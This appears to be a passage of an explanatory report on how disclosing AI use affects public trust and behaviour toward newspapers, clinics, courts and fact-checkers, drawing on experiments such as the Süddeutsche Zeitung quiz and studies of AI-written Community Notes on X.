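Willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than trust did, with no significant differences in the first experiment. Every consultation ended with a worrying result, so following the advice may have seemed the safer choice even to people who had doubts.

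The participants were about 25 years old on average, and most were part-time students, so older eye patients may react differently. Judging first also takes time, and hospitals often adopt AI to save time.

### "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted"

Editors also have to choose a word for what AI did. Merle, Schneider and Krueger compared three in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026). They showed 415 Americans a short fashion story from either Reuters or a marketing company's blog, with a label calling it AI-influenced, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Readers rated the story's credibility at 5.03 out of 7 when it was labeled "AI-influenced", 4.41 for "AI-assisted" and 3.85 for "AI-generated". The gap between the last two is about 0.36 standard deviations.

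The choice of label did not significantly affect the source's credibility, whether the source was the blog or Reuters. But every story carried one of the three labels, so the experiment could not detect a loss that all three caused equally. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that knowledge of AI affected readers' judgments less than the researchers had expected.

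The researchers say that the label "AI-influenced" seems best at preserving a story's credibility, but they insist that a label should match how the story was made, so this one won't suit every story. The three labels describe different ways of working, so readers who trusted an "AI-generated" story less may have been responding sensibly to what they learned.

A softer label informs readers if it gives them a more accurate idea of how the article was made. Suppose readers who see "AI-assisted" guess that AI wrote 20% of an article, while those who see "AI-generated" guess 100%. If AI wrote 80%, the softer label leaves readers wrong by 60 percentage points and the harsher one by 20. If AI wrote 10%, the softer label leaves them wrong by 10 points and the harsher one by 90.

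Readers seem to take "assistance" to mean something modest. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), when comments were labelled as human with AI assistance, participants often described them as a person's own writing that AI had polished. When comments were labelled as AI with human assistance, participants were more likely to describe them as mainly the AI's work, with a person supervising or correcting it.

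Some newsrooms use "assist" to cover more than polishing. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a job at Cleveland.com in which one person uses a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles and then checks the facts. According to Press Gazette, the site's Express Desk tells readers that it "uses AI tools to assist in producing content". If that desk works the same way, readers who take "assist" to mean polishing will underestimate the AI's role.

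### One line or a paragraph

A longer disclosure could correct such misunderstandings, but it may also put readers off. Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in the Netherlands in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026). All participants first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight more with a one-line disclosure, and the other read eight with a detailed disclosure that described the AI's tasks, promised human review and gave an address for reporting errors. AI had helped produce all the articles, which were attributed to invented outlets.

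| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Chose to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The detailed disclosures lowered trust in lifestyle articles and reduced subscriptions, but the one-line disclosures did not clearly reduce either. Even the detailed disclosures barely changed trust in political articles or in the outlet.

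The study is too small to be conclusive. The researchers recruited 40 people and excluded six who did not notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, although the instructions told them to read it. The published percentages imply that 16 of the remaining 34 saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones. Each person made two subscription decisions after seeing disclosures, so the 28% is 10 decisions out of 36. Six more decisions to subscribe would have brought that rate level with the one-line group's. The fall from 50% to 28% also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

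Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so boredom could have lowered the later ratings. But the one-line group read in the same order and its ratings did not fall, so it is reasonable to suspect that long disclosures put some readers off. Short disclosures may also do some harm, since a study this small could easily miss a drop like the 0.17 standard deviations that Toff and Simon found.

The reason for the drop is also unclear. The long version differed from the short one in several ways besides length, and an address for reporting errors may make readers think about errors. The short version was vague. For light editing, it said only that an AI tool had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process", and one participant doubted that their mother would know what that meant.

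A bare "AI-generated" label could lower trust by being vague, since readers in Altay and Gilardi's study took it to mean that nobody had supervised the AI. More detail may therefore help when a short label leads readers to overestimate AI's role, and hurt when it leads them to underestimate it.

Both kinds of disclosure increased source-checking, which Prajod and colleagues had included as a possible sign of distrust. But when participants explained why they had checked a source, they mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust. An outlet that wants careful readers could count the extra checking as a success.

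Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it had done worse on subscriptions. Another 11 preferred one line, and 8 of them suggested a short label that readers could open for more information. That would suit people who want the detail, but many others would never open it, so the label has to be accurate by itself.

### Approval and certification

An institution can ask someone else to vouch for its AI instead of describing it at length. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues tested how much such an endorsement would help. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI makes an initial diagnosis of a rash from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits with varying features. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance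 that people would choose a visit.

| Feature | Compared with | Added chance of choosing the visit |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
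| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information on the data | 11.9 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 points |

The effects on trust followed much the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most, but this depends partly on their baseline, an AI system worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly choose. Replacing a system as good as a general practitioner with one better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points from having a clinician in the room.

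Certification by a famous hospital persuaded patients as much as approval by the federal regulator did, and local certification persuaded them less. But local certification may tell patients more about their own care, because it can show that the system works in their particular hospital, which national approval cannot do.

People were no less willing to choose AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than AI whose training data they knew nothing about. Since they clearly preferred representative data, they may have assumed the worst when the information was missing, as the theory of unravelling predicts. However, the description included the words "no information received", which made the gap harder to miss than if the data had not been mentioned at all.

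Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results cannot show whether certification would make patients trust an AI-assisted visit as much as one without AI. They also do not show how the effects combine. A second certificate may add little trust for someone who already knows that the FDA has approved a system. It is even less clear how much a seal would help a newspaper, whose readers might not recognise the organisation that issued it.

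### How framing can help without removing the penalty

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people learned that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that tasks, labels and oversight matter, because the studies mostly make different comparisons. Schilke and Reimann compared disclosure with no disclosure, whereas Merle and colleagues compared one AI label with another, and Bracic and colleagues compared one AI-assisted visit with another.

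In an experiment by Mattis and colleagues, every disclosure lowered trust, but some lowered it more than others. Suppose, for example, that readers would give a story 5 points with no label, 4.8 with "AI-influenced" and 4.2 with "AI-generated". Choosing "AI-influenced" over "AI-generated" would raise the score by 0.6 points, but it would still be lower than with no label.

The eye consultations are harder to reconcile with a general penalty, because some uses of AI did no worse than a doctor who did not use it, possibly because patients already expect an eye doctor to use machines. Software that highlights part of a scan may seem like another instrument, in a way that AI grading does not. If so, the result fits Schilke and Reimann's legitimacy explanation, and institutions will lose the least trust when AI resembles tools that people already accept in that job.

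### Whether anyone really checks

Promising human review is one of the most common ways to reassure people about AI use. Most of the newsroom disclosures in the Trusting News project included this promise, and patients said human review would raise their trust in AI-written trial documents. But people would respond to the promise the same way even if the reviewer had barely checked the text.

Doctors who review AI drafts can miss serious mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct it adequately,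 and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

This was a small simulation, but the result matters for clinics that handle many messages. Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 replies a week and 10 of them contain a serious error. If doctors miss 70% of such errors, 7 faulty replies will reach patients each week under a doctor's name.

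Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the shares were 79.7% and 19.8%.

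Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a paper on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors may catch these errors more easily than errors in replies to patients, because they remember what they said, while checking a reply can mean searching the medical record. The same paper warns that omissions are hard to spot, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

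Clinicians don't use every AI draft, either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more text to review.

Careful checking takes time that AI was supposed to save. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision tend to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high.

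Newsrooms face the same pressure. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* relays a report that one Fortune journalist has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, producing more in six months than any colleague did in a year. That pace leaves less time for each story, though it does not show that the checking was poor.

Requiring review does not always prevent errors. The Sacramento Bee used an AI tool to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell, and one sentence confused the accounts of different women. Columbia Journalism Review reported that someone had reviewed the article, as company policy required.

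In Cleveland, staff and management disagree about how much AI-generated stories are checked. A press report in the AI Incident Database cites a journalist who says the stories get minimal safeguards. The editor, Chris Quinn, replies that a reporter and an editor review every one. Readers cannot tell who is right, and a byline may not help them. Press Gazette reports that a Cleveland.com story ran under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and who says she neither wrote nor reviewed it. The site later removed her name and said adding it was a mistake.

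Better AI could make reviewers less careful, because they would see fewer mistakes to remind them to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects, and they often remained confident after missing one. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after an obvious failure, and only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly since the failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people check most closely just after seeing a mistake.

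*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to form a judgment before they see the AI's answer. Participants in the eye consultations trusted doctors more when the doctors judged first, so the practice could improve both reliability and credibility. The paper also recommends limiting reviewers' workloads, requiring a written reason for agreeing with the AI, and auditing a sample of approvals.

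An institution could also test its reviewers and publish the results. A newspaper might insert 50 known errors into its AI drafts over a year, check each draft before publication to remove any its editors missed, and report how many they caught. Readers would learn far more from "our editors caught 45 out of 50" than from a promise that a journalist reviews everything.

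## Whether lower stated trust changes what people do

Testing reviewers and publishing the results take time and money, as do almost all other ways of protecting an institution's credibility. How much an institution should spend on them depends partly on whether people who say they trust it less also behave differently.

In most of the experiments described so far, people rated a source on a scale. Outside an experiment, people usually face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to keep a subscription or take a medicine. Lower trust changes that choice only for people who were already close to changing their minds.

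Suppose patients rate a clinic out of 10, their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and anyone who rates it below 5 goes elsewhere. The clinic then discloses that it uses AI, and every rating falls by 0.3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the average rating was 7, the share of patients below 5 rises from about 9% to 13%. If the average was 5.5, the share rises from 37% to 45%, so the clinic loses about twice as many patients from the same fall in trust. But if the next clinic is three hours away, patients may leave only if their rating is below 2, and a clinic with an average of 7 loses almost nobody.

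Behaviour therefore depends on people's alternatives as well as on their trust, and the alternatives differ greatly between the four fields.

| Field | Behaviour that would count as a loss | Why people may carry on as before |
|---|---|---|
| News | Cancelling a subscription, visiting less often | Habit, or no other paper covers their town |
| Medicine | Not booking, skipping treatment, hiding symptoms | They are ill and other doctors are full |
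| Courts | Ignoring orders, refusing to testify | The court can force them to comply |
| Science | Refusing to join trials or follow health advice | They rarely know which studies the advice rests on |

Some of these losses are hard to see. For example, a patient may keep every appointment but stop mentioning embarrassing symptoms. Even the lower willingness to book in the advertisement experiments on family doctors reflects only what participants predicted they would do, because none of them had to find another doctor.

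### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

An experiment at a German newspaper shows that trust and behaviour can move in opposite directions. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which was run with the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected Munich paper with about 285,000 online subscribers. One of the researchers works at SZ. They registered the trial in advance as *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*.

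In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to spot which ones AI had made. The other half saw similar pictures, all real, and tried to name the countries they came from. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the country quiz, so the AI quiz showed them first-hand how convincing fakes can be.

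The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations. The trust figure is an average across several sources, including the SZ, public broadcasters and TikTok. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) give fuller results in a later presentation with the same title. Trust in the SZ itself fell by about 0.02 points on a scale with a maximum of 3, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations.

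Yet these readers' daily visits to the SZ rose by 2.5% over the next three days, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The increase then faded and was no longer statistically significant after the first five days.

Readers who had taken the AI quiz were also more likely to keep their subscriptions, with retention 1.1% higher after five months. Roughly 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, against a little under 3% of the AI group, a drop of about a third. The researchers could link only about 6,000 readers to their subscription records, and the margin of error runs from about 3 to 21 extra subscribers kept per 1,000. They estimated that the higher retention was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

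What readers said they would pay for news did not change, so a survey alone would have missed the gain.

The quiz format can't explain these results, because both groups took a quiz. The quiz's difficulty doesn't seem to explain them either, since comparison readers who found their quiz hard did not visit more often than those who found it easy. The AI group also did not click on more articles about AI.

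These are averages, and the readers who lost trust may not be the ones who visited more. The extra visits came from people who already read the SZ heavily, while light readers' habits barely changed. Readers in the comparison group rated their trust in the paper at 2.91 out of 3 on average, so even after the fall nearly everyone still trusted it. The result might be quite different for a paper whose readers were already thinking of leaving.

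The loss of trust may also have been temporary. A further survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust between people who had received the AI treatment and those who had not.

### Why a less trusted paper can gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each news source gives a noisy signal of the truth. A source's variance measures how far its reports tend to stray from the facts, and readers prefer sources with lower variance. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an ordinary source. A trustworthy newspaper can check pictures and claims before publishing, so its variance rises by only *α*Δ, where *α* is between 0 and 1.

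A simple version of this idea assumes that readers divide their attention between a newspaper and other sources in proportion to 1 divided by each one's variance. The newspaper's share of attention is then

*w* = (1/*v*<sub>N</sub>) / (1/*v*<sub>N</sub> + 1/*v*<sub>O</sub>)

where *v*<sub>N</sub> is the newspaper's variance and *v*<sub>O</sub> is that of the other sources. The table uses invented figures in which AI fakes add 5 to the variance of other sources.

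| | Newspaper's variance | Other sources' variance | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| After, newspaper keeps out none of the extra error (*α* = 1) | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| After, newspaper keeps out most of it (*α* = 0.2) | 2 | 8 | 80% |

In the last row, the newspaper has become less reliable, so readers are right to trust it less. But it still gains readers because the other sources have declined faster. With these figures, it gains readers whenever *α* is below one-third, that is, whenever it keeps out more than two-thirds of the extra error.

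The experiment fits this model but doesn't prove it. The published results cover visits to the SZ but not to its rivals, so they don't show whether readers switched from worse sources. The quiz may instead have reminded loyal readers why they pay for a newspaper.

Warnings about AI might also make people more suspicious of everything. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether lessons about generative AI help people tell genuine news from false, notes that people already worry a good deal about misinformation, though they encounter it less often than many assume. It warns that generative AI may add to this worry and so damage trust in democratic institutions. If readers came to suspect every source equally, they would fall in the middle row of the table, where a good newspaper loses part of its advantage.

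### A newspaper that uses AI itself

The SZ quiz was about fakes in the wider world, not the paper's own use of AI, so the extra visits are no evidence that readers forgive a newspaper for using it. If anything, the SZ presented itself as an alternative to AI, with the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated."

When readers know that an outlet uses AI, the model's prediction depends on how they think this affects *α*. If they believe that AI lets more errors into the paper, they will expect the paper to keep out less of the extra error, so *α* will be higher. In the example, raising *α* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the newspaper's share of attention from 80% to about 70%, which is less than it had before the fakes appeared. The outlet would then lose readers just when reliable sources were becoming more valuable. If it used AI to detect doctored photographs, and readers believed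 that this worked, *α* would fall and the outlet would gain readers.

The SZ experiment tested neither prediction. A future trial could test them by telling a random half of the people who take the AI quiz that the newspaper also uses AI to draft some of its articles.

The same team has run a larger follow-up with the SZ, but on a different question. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the researchers planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups. One group would get an email linking to an article and quiz on how to spot AI-generated videos, a second would get an email linking to an unrelated SZ story, and the third would get nothing. Comparing the two emailed groups would separate the effect of the article and quiz from that of a reminder to visit the site. The registry lists the trial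 as completed in October 2025, but neither it nor the team's July 2026 presentation includes results.

### What people do after a disclosure

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested how people behave when an outlet uses AI. They showed 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Participants saw either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label giving its source. They then chose whether to sign up for the site's weekly newsletter.

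| | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| **Real photograph** | 36.5% signed up | 39.3% signed up |
| **AI image** | 37.0% signed up | 37.2% signed up |

Labelling the AI image made almost no difference to sign-ups, although readers who saw it rated the outlet's quality lower than readers who saw the labelled photograph. None of the differences in sign-ups was statistically significant, but the study was designed to detect changes of about 6 to 8 percentage points and could have missed smaller ones.

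Many participants seem to have overlooked or forgotten the label. Only 52% of those who saw the labelled AI image later said AI had made it, compared with 46% of those who saw it without a label. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% thought AI had made it.

People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, whether or not they were right. If that belief caused the whole difference, a label that convinced 6 more readers in 100 would lower sign-ups by only 0.6 percentage points, far too little for the study to detect. A more noticeable label could lower them further. But the belief may not be the cause, because the researchers asked about the picture after people had decided whether to sign up. People who already disliked the site may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI.

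Fewer of Prajod and colleagues' participants chose to subscribe to a free newsletter after detailed disclosures of AI use, but that result is based on a few dozen decisions, and signing up for something free is a weaker test than spending money. Much more data is available from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards unfinished games, gadgets and other projects.

In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the rule. AI-related projects raised 39.8% less after the rule and attracted 23.9% fewer backers, relative to the change among other projects over the same period.

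This drop is much larger than most of the falls in ratings, but it does not isolate the effect of disclosure. Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". About 15% of projects met that definition, but only 6% of all projects after the rule included an AI disclosure. Most AI-related projects therefore probably disclosed nothing in the new section, and visitors could read about the AI in the project descriptions anyway.

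If the disclosures alone caused the 39.8% fall, projects that carried one must have lost roughly 70% of their funding or more. After the rule, projects with a disclosure raised far less than projects without one, but their creators may also have differed in other ways, such as skill or experience. Part of the fall may come from another change that affected AI projects at about the same time, such as an increase in poor ones. AI projects and the projects they were compared with had followed similar trends during the year before the rule, which makes the comparison more credible but doesn't rule out such a change.

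The figure is also a poor guide to established institutions. Kickstarter's backers choose among thousands of projects, mostly by strangers, and lose nothing by leaving the page. A patient with chest pain or a tenant with a court date can't leave so freely. The institutions most like a Kickstarter project are probably a new website looking for its first subscribers or a laboratory asking the public for donations.

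The pattern of the losses may carry over to trusted institutions better than their size does. Projects lost more when AI did most of the creative work. Wang and Liang found the same pattern in a small online experiment, where willingness to pledge averaged 4.6 out of 7 when AI played a limited part and 1.9 when it played a large one. Participants also thought the creator was less competent when AI did more of the work.

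Specific disclosures also did better than vague ones on Kickstarter. Very enthusiastic disclosures did worse, apparently because they made people suspect that the creator was exaggerating what the AI could do. In contrast, detail seemed to put off the newspaper readers in Prajod and colleagues' study. Backers can use the detail to decide whether a stranger can deliver a product, while someone who opens a lifestyle article may just want to read it.

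### Choosing a source for its convenience

People's use of AI also shows that trust is only one reason to choose a source. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of nine countries, 64% said they used AI because it gave faster and easier answers, and 56% liked being able to ask questions in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources, according to Simon.

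Most people who use AI for information also trust it. Among those who used it to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news. They seem to choose the most convenient source that is reliable enough. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that the institute's separate *Digital News Report* found less trust among people who use chatbots for news, at 44%. Only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources, so even most of the people who doubt the chatbots seldom check.

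An institution can therefore lose people even if they trust it as much as before. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news less, and search engines even less. A newspaper that avoids AI to protect its credibility may still lose readers to a faster chatbot. A clinic that uses AI to answer messages within an hour may keep its patients even if they trust its replies slightly less.

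### Whether trust is worth measuring

If trust predicts behaviour so poorly, institutions may be wrong to worry about it. Emily Bell argues in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Trust Trap* (December 2026) that trust was never a good measure of journalism's quality. In Bell's view, trust depends more on feelings than on facts, and people trust individuals more easily than organisations. When a populist government attacks a good newspaper, trust in the paper falls even if its reporting is strong. Bell adds that trust has little to do with whether an outlet makes money, and the SZ's results partly support this.

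Recent American polling also fits the argument. In 2026, Gallup found that 33% of adults trusted the media to report fully, accurately and fairly. This was a small recovery, and most of it came from Republicans. A change concentrated in one party probably reflects politics more than better reporting.

A preoccupation with trust can even harm an institution. In *The Trust Trap*, an essay with the same title as Bell's, Moynihan (2026) warns that people use public distrust as an excuse to take over institutions and then weaken them. Moynihan's examples include Jeff Bezos, the owner of the Washington Post, who cited low trust in the media when he stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate in 2024.

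Bell is right that a trust score can't replace checking whether articles are accurate, because it measures whether people believe a newspaper, not whether they should. But the argument works better for newspapers than for courts or public health agencies. A newspaper can survive with a loyal minority of the public as readers, while a court needs most people to obey it willingly, including those who lose their cases.

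Suppose a court orders 1,000 people a year to pay damages, and its officers have time to collect from 100 who refuse. If 92% pay willingly, the officers can collect from the other 80. If only 88% do, 120 people refuse and 20 of them avoid paying. Others may then notice that refusing sometimes works.

Vaccination has a similar threshold. If each person with a disease would infect five others in a population with no immunity, outbreaks shrink only when more than 80% of people are immune. With a vaccine that always works, a fall in coverage from 82% to 78% would let outbreaks grow. Losing 4 readers in 100 would hurt a newspaper, but its remaining readers would get the same newspaper as before, whereas people who turn down a vaccine also put others at risk.

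In Long's experiment, people trusted the CDC less after learning that it had concealed its use of AI. The experiment did not measure whether they became less willing to follow the agency's advice, which matters more for public health.

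## Institutions that correct AI-made falsehoods

Losing credibility is especially harmful for institutions that correct other people's errors. A health agency's rebuttal of a vaccine rumour, or a fact-checker's evidence that a video is fake, only helps people who believe it. Anyone can now use AI to make convincing falsehoods quickly, so fact-checkers, newsrooms and public agencies may need AI to keep up, but using it may lead people to doubt their corrections.

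The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries. About half (49.6%) called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, and 42.3% called them a moderate one. Yet 38.3% had cut full-time staff during 2025, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. More than half had built AI tools into their work, and 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier.

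Two in five fact-checkers surveyed said they told readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact-check. Another 4.6% said they did not, and about half said the question did not apply to them, perhaps because they used AI only for minor tasks.

### What AI does in a fact-check

A fact-checker first has to find claims worth checking. The British charity Full Fact has built tools for this that more than 40 organisations use (Full Fact, *How AI can help fact checkers*, 2025). On a typical weekday, the software scans about a third of a million sentences from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records. It labels each claim by topic, type and speaker, then scores how likely it is to be worth a person's time. In one case it found the section of a two-hour podcast that contained serious vaccine misinformation.

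The next step is to match new claims to earlier checks, because politicians and newspapers often repeat a claim after somebody has corrected it. Full Fact's software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Early versions often confused different people or places, so the team added software that recognises names and trained another model to estimate the chance of a true match. In the Philippines, VERA Files has a chatbot that answers the public's questions from more than 5,400 past fact-checks, according to JournalismAI's *Vera Files*.

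Fact-checkers then have to gather evidence and write the article. In the network's survey, 77.4% of organisations used AI for research and 30.7% for writing or editing. JournalismAI's *Chequeado* describes an assistant that an Argentine fact-checking organisation built into Google Docs to help draft text and validate sources. Researchers have automated more of the writing with QRAFT, in which one AI agent picks out the key facts and plans the article, a second writes it and a third edits it (MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles*).

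Full Fact left research and writing to people. In February 2025 its team said they never used AI to judge whether a claim was true, because no model could do so reliably. Models have improved greatly since then, and AI accounts on the social network X now judge claims thousands of times a month.

AI might be safer to use in the early steps of fact-checking. These steps affect which falsehoods get checked, but readers don't have to trust the AI that found a claim to believe the correction. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed 20 fact-checkers in southern Europe in 2024 and found that they used AI mainly for gathering, monitoring and detection. But readers may not distinguish between early and later uses, since even AI transcription slightly lowered trust in the first Trusting News experiment.

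### AI-written notes on X

X runs the largest experiment in AI-written corrections. Its Community Notes programme lets volunteers write short notes under misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. Since September 2025, X has also let approved AI accounts write notes, but people still rate them.

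AI accounts were soon writing more of the visible notes than volunteers were. An early analysis by the Tow Center, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to the newsletter Indicator, which described the operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

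The largest operator is X's own Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. It drafts several notes for a post, discards those that other models predict raters will dislike, and deletes published notes that start to get poor ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

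Community Notes was meant to get its legitimacy from ordinary users correcting one another. People still decide which notes appear, but many readers may not know when the company's software wrote a note. The AI label appears on the rating form and the note's detail page, so people who read only the note under a post may never see it.

In February 2026 X introduced Community Notes that AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that 4.8% of the suggestions opposed the use of AI itself. The notes improved with revision, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. This doesn't show that people and AI write badly together, because the typical collaborative note had five raters, half the number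 it effectively needed.

### Whether the AI's corrections are any good

Other studies also compare how often AI and human notes are rated highly enough to be shown, but the results depend on which human notes they include. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found the reverse in a field test, where 13.1% of notes from their AI writer were shown, compared with 18.0% of human notes.

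R Street compared AI notes with all human notes on X, including many on posts that few people saw. This gave the AI accounts an advantage, because they choose from posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker avoided this by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. But their AI could write a note only after users had flagged a post, so about two-thirds of the human notes on those posts were written before the AI's and had longer to collect ratings.

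To allow for this, Li and Bakker also compared AI and human notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 versus 0.18). When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons.

A helpful note can still be incorrect. Raters who criticised a note could tag it as incorrect, and did so about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). The AI cited more reliable sources on average, according to ratings of the websites it linked to. Its clearest weakness was judging when to correct somebody. Critics tagged 36.6% of its notes as unnecessary, compared with 25.7% of human notes, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

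AI notes also depend on the news agencies and professional fact-checkers they might seem to replace. R Street found that the notes often cite Reuters, the Associated Press, Snopes and PolitiFact. If fact-checkers keep cutting staff, the AI accounts will have fewer human investigations to cite.

### How people rate corrections from AI

The raters in Li and Bakker's study could see which notes came from AI and still rated those notes higher on average. As with the patient messages at Duke, better text may have outweighed a dislike of the AI label, but the study can't separate the two effects.

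Experiments that vary the source of a correction have mixed results. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that 480 people rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones, but rated joint human-AI fact-checks higher. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 Americans posts that either an AI system or people had supposedly marked false. Participants trusted both sources about equally. They thought AI was more objective and precise but lacked human judgment, and the effects of these beliefs on trust roughly cancelled out.

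Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that people in the study preferred some explanation to none. Chen, Dai and Mou (2026), in *AI Claims Authority*, found that corrections from AI were less credible when they appealed to authority instead of evidence. A fact-checker that uses AI should therefore show readers the document or footage that disproves a claim rather than rely on its own reputation.

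Readers' politics also affects how they respond to AI fact-checks. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both. The experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had much experience with generative AI.

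Li and Bakker's more recent data show a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), both neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. AI corrections may therefore improve least on human ones among people who already have little trust in fact-checkers.

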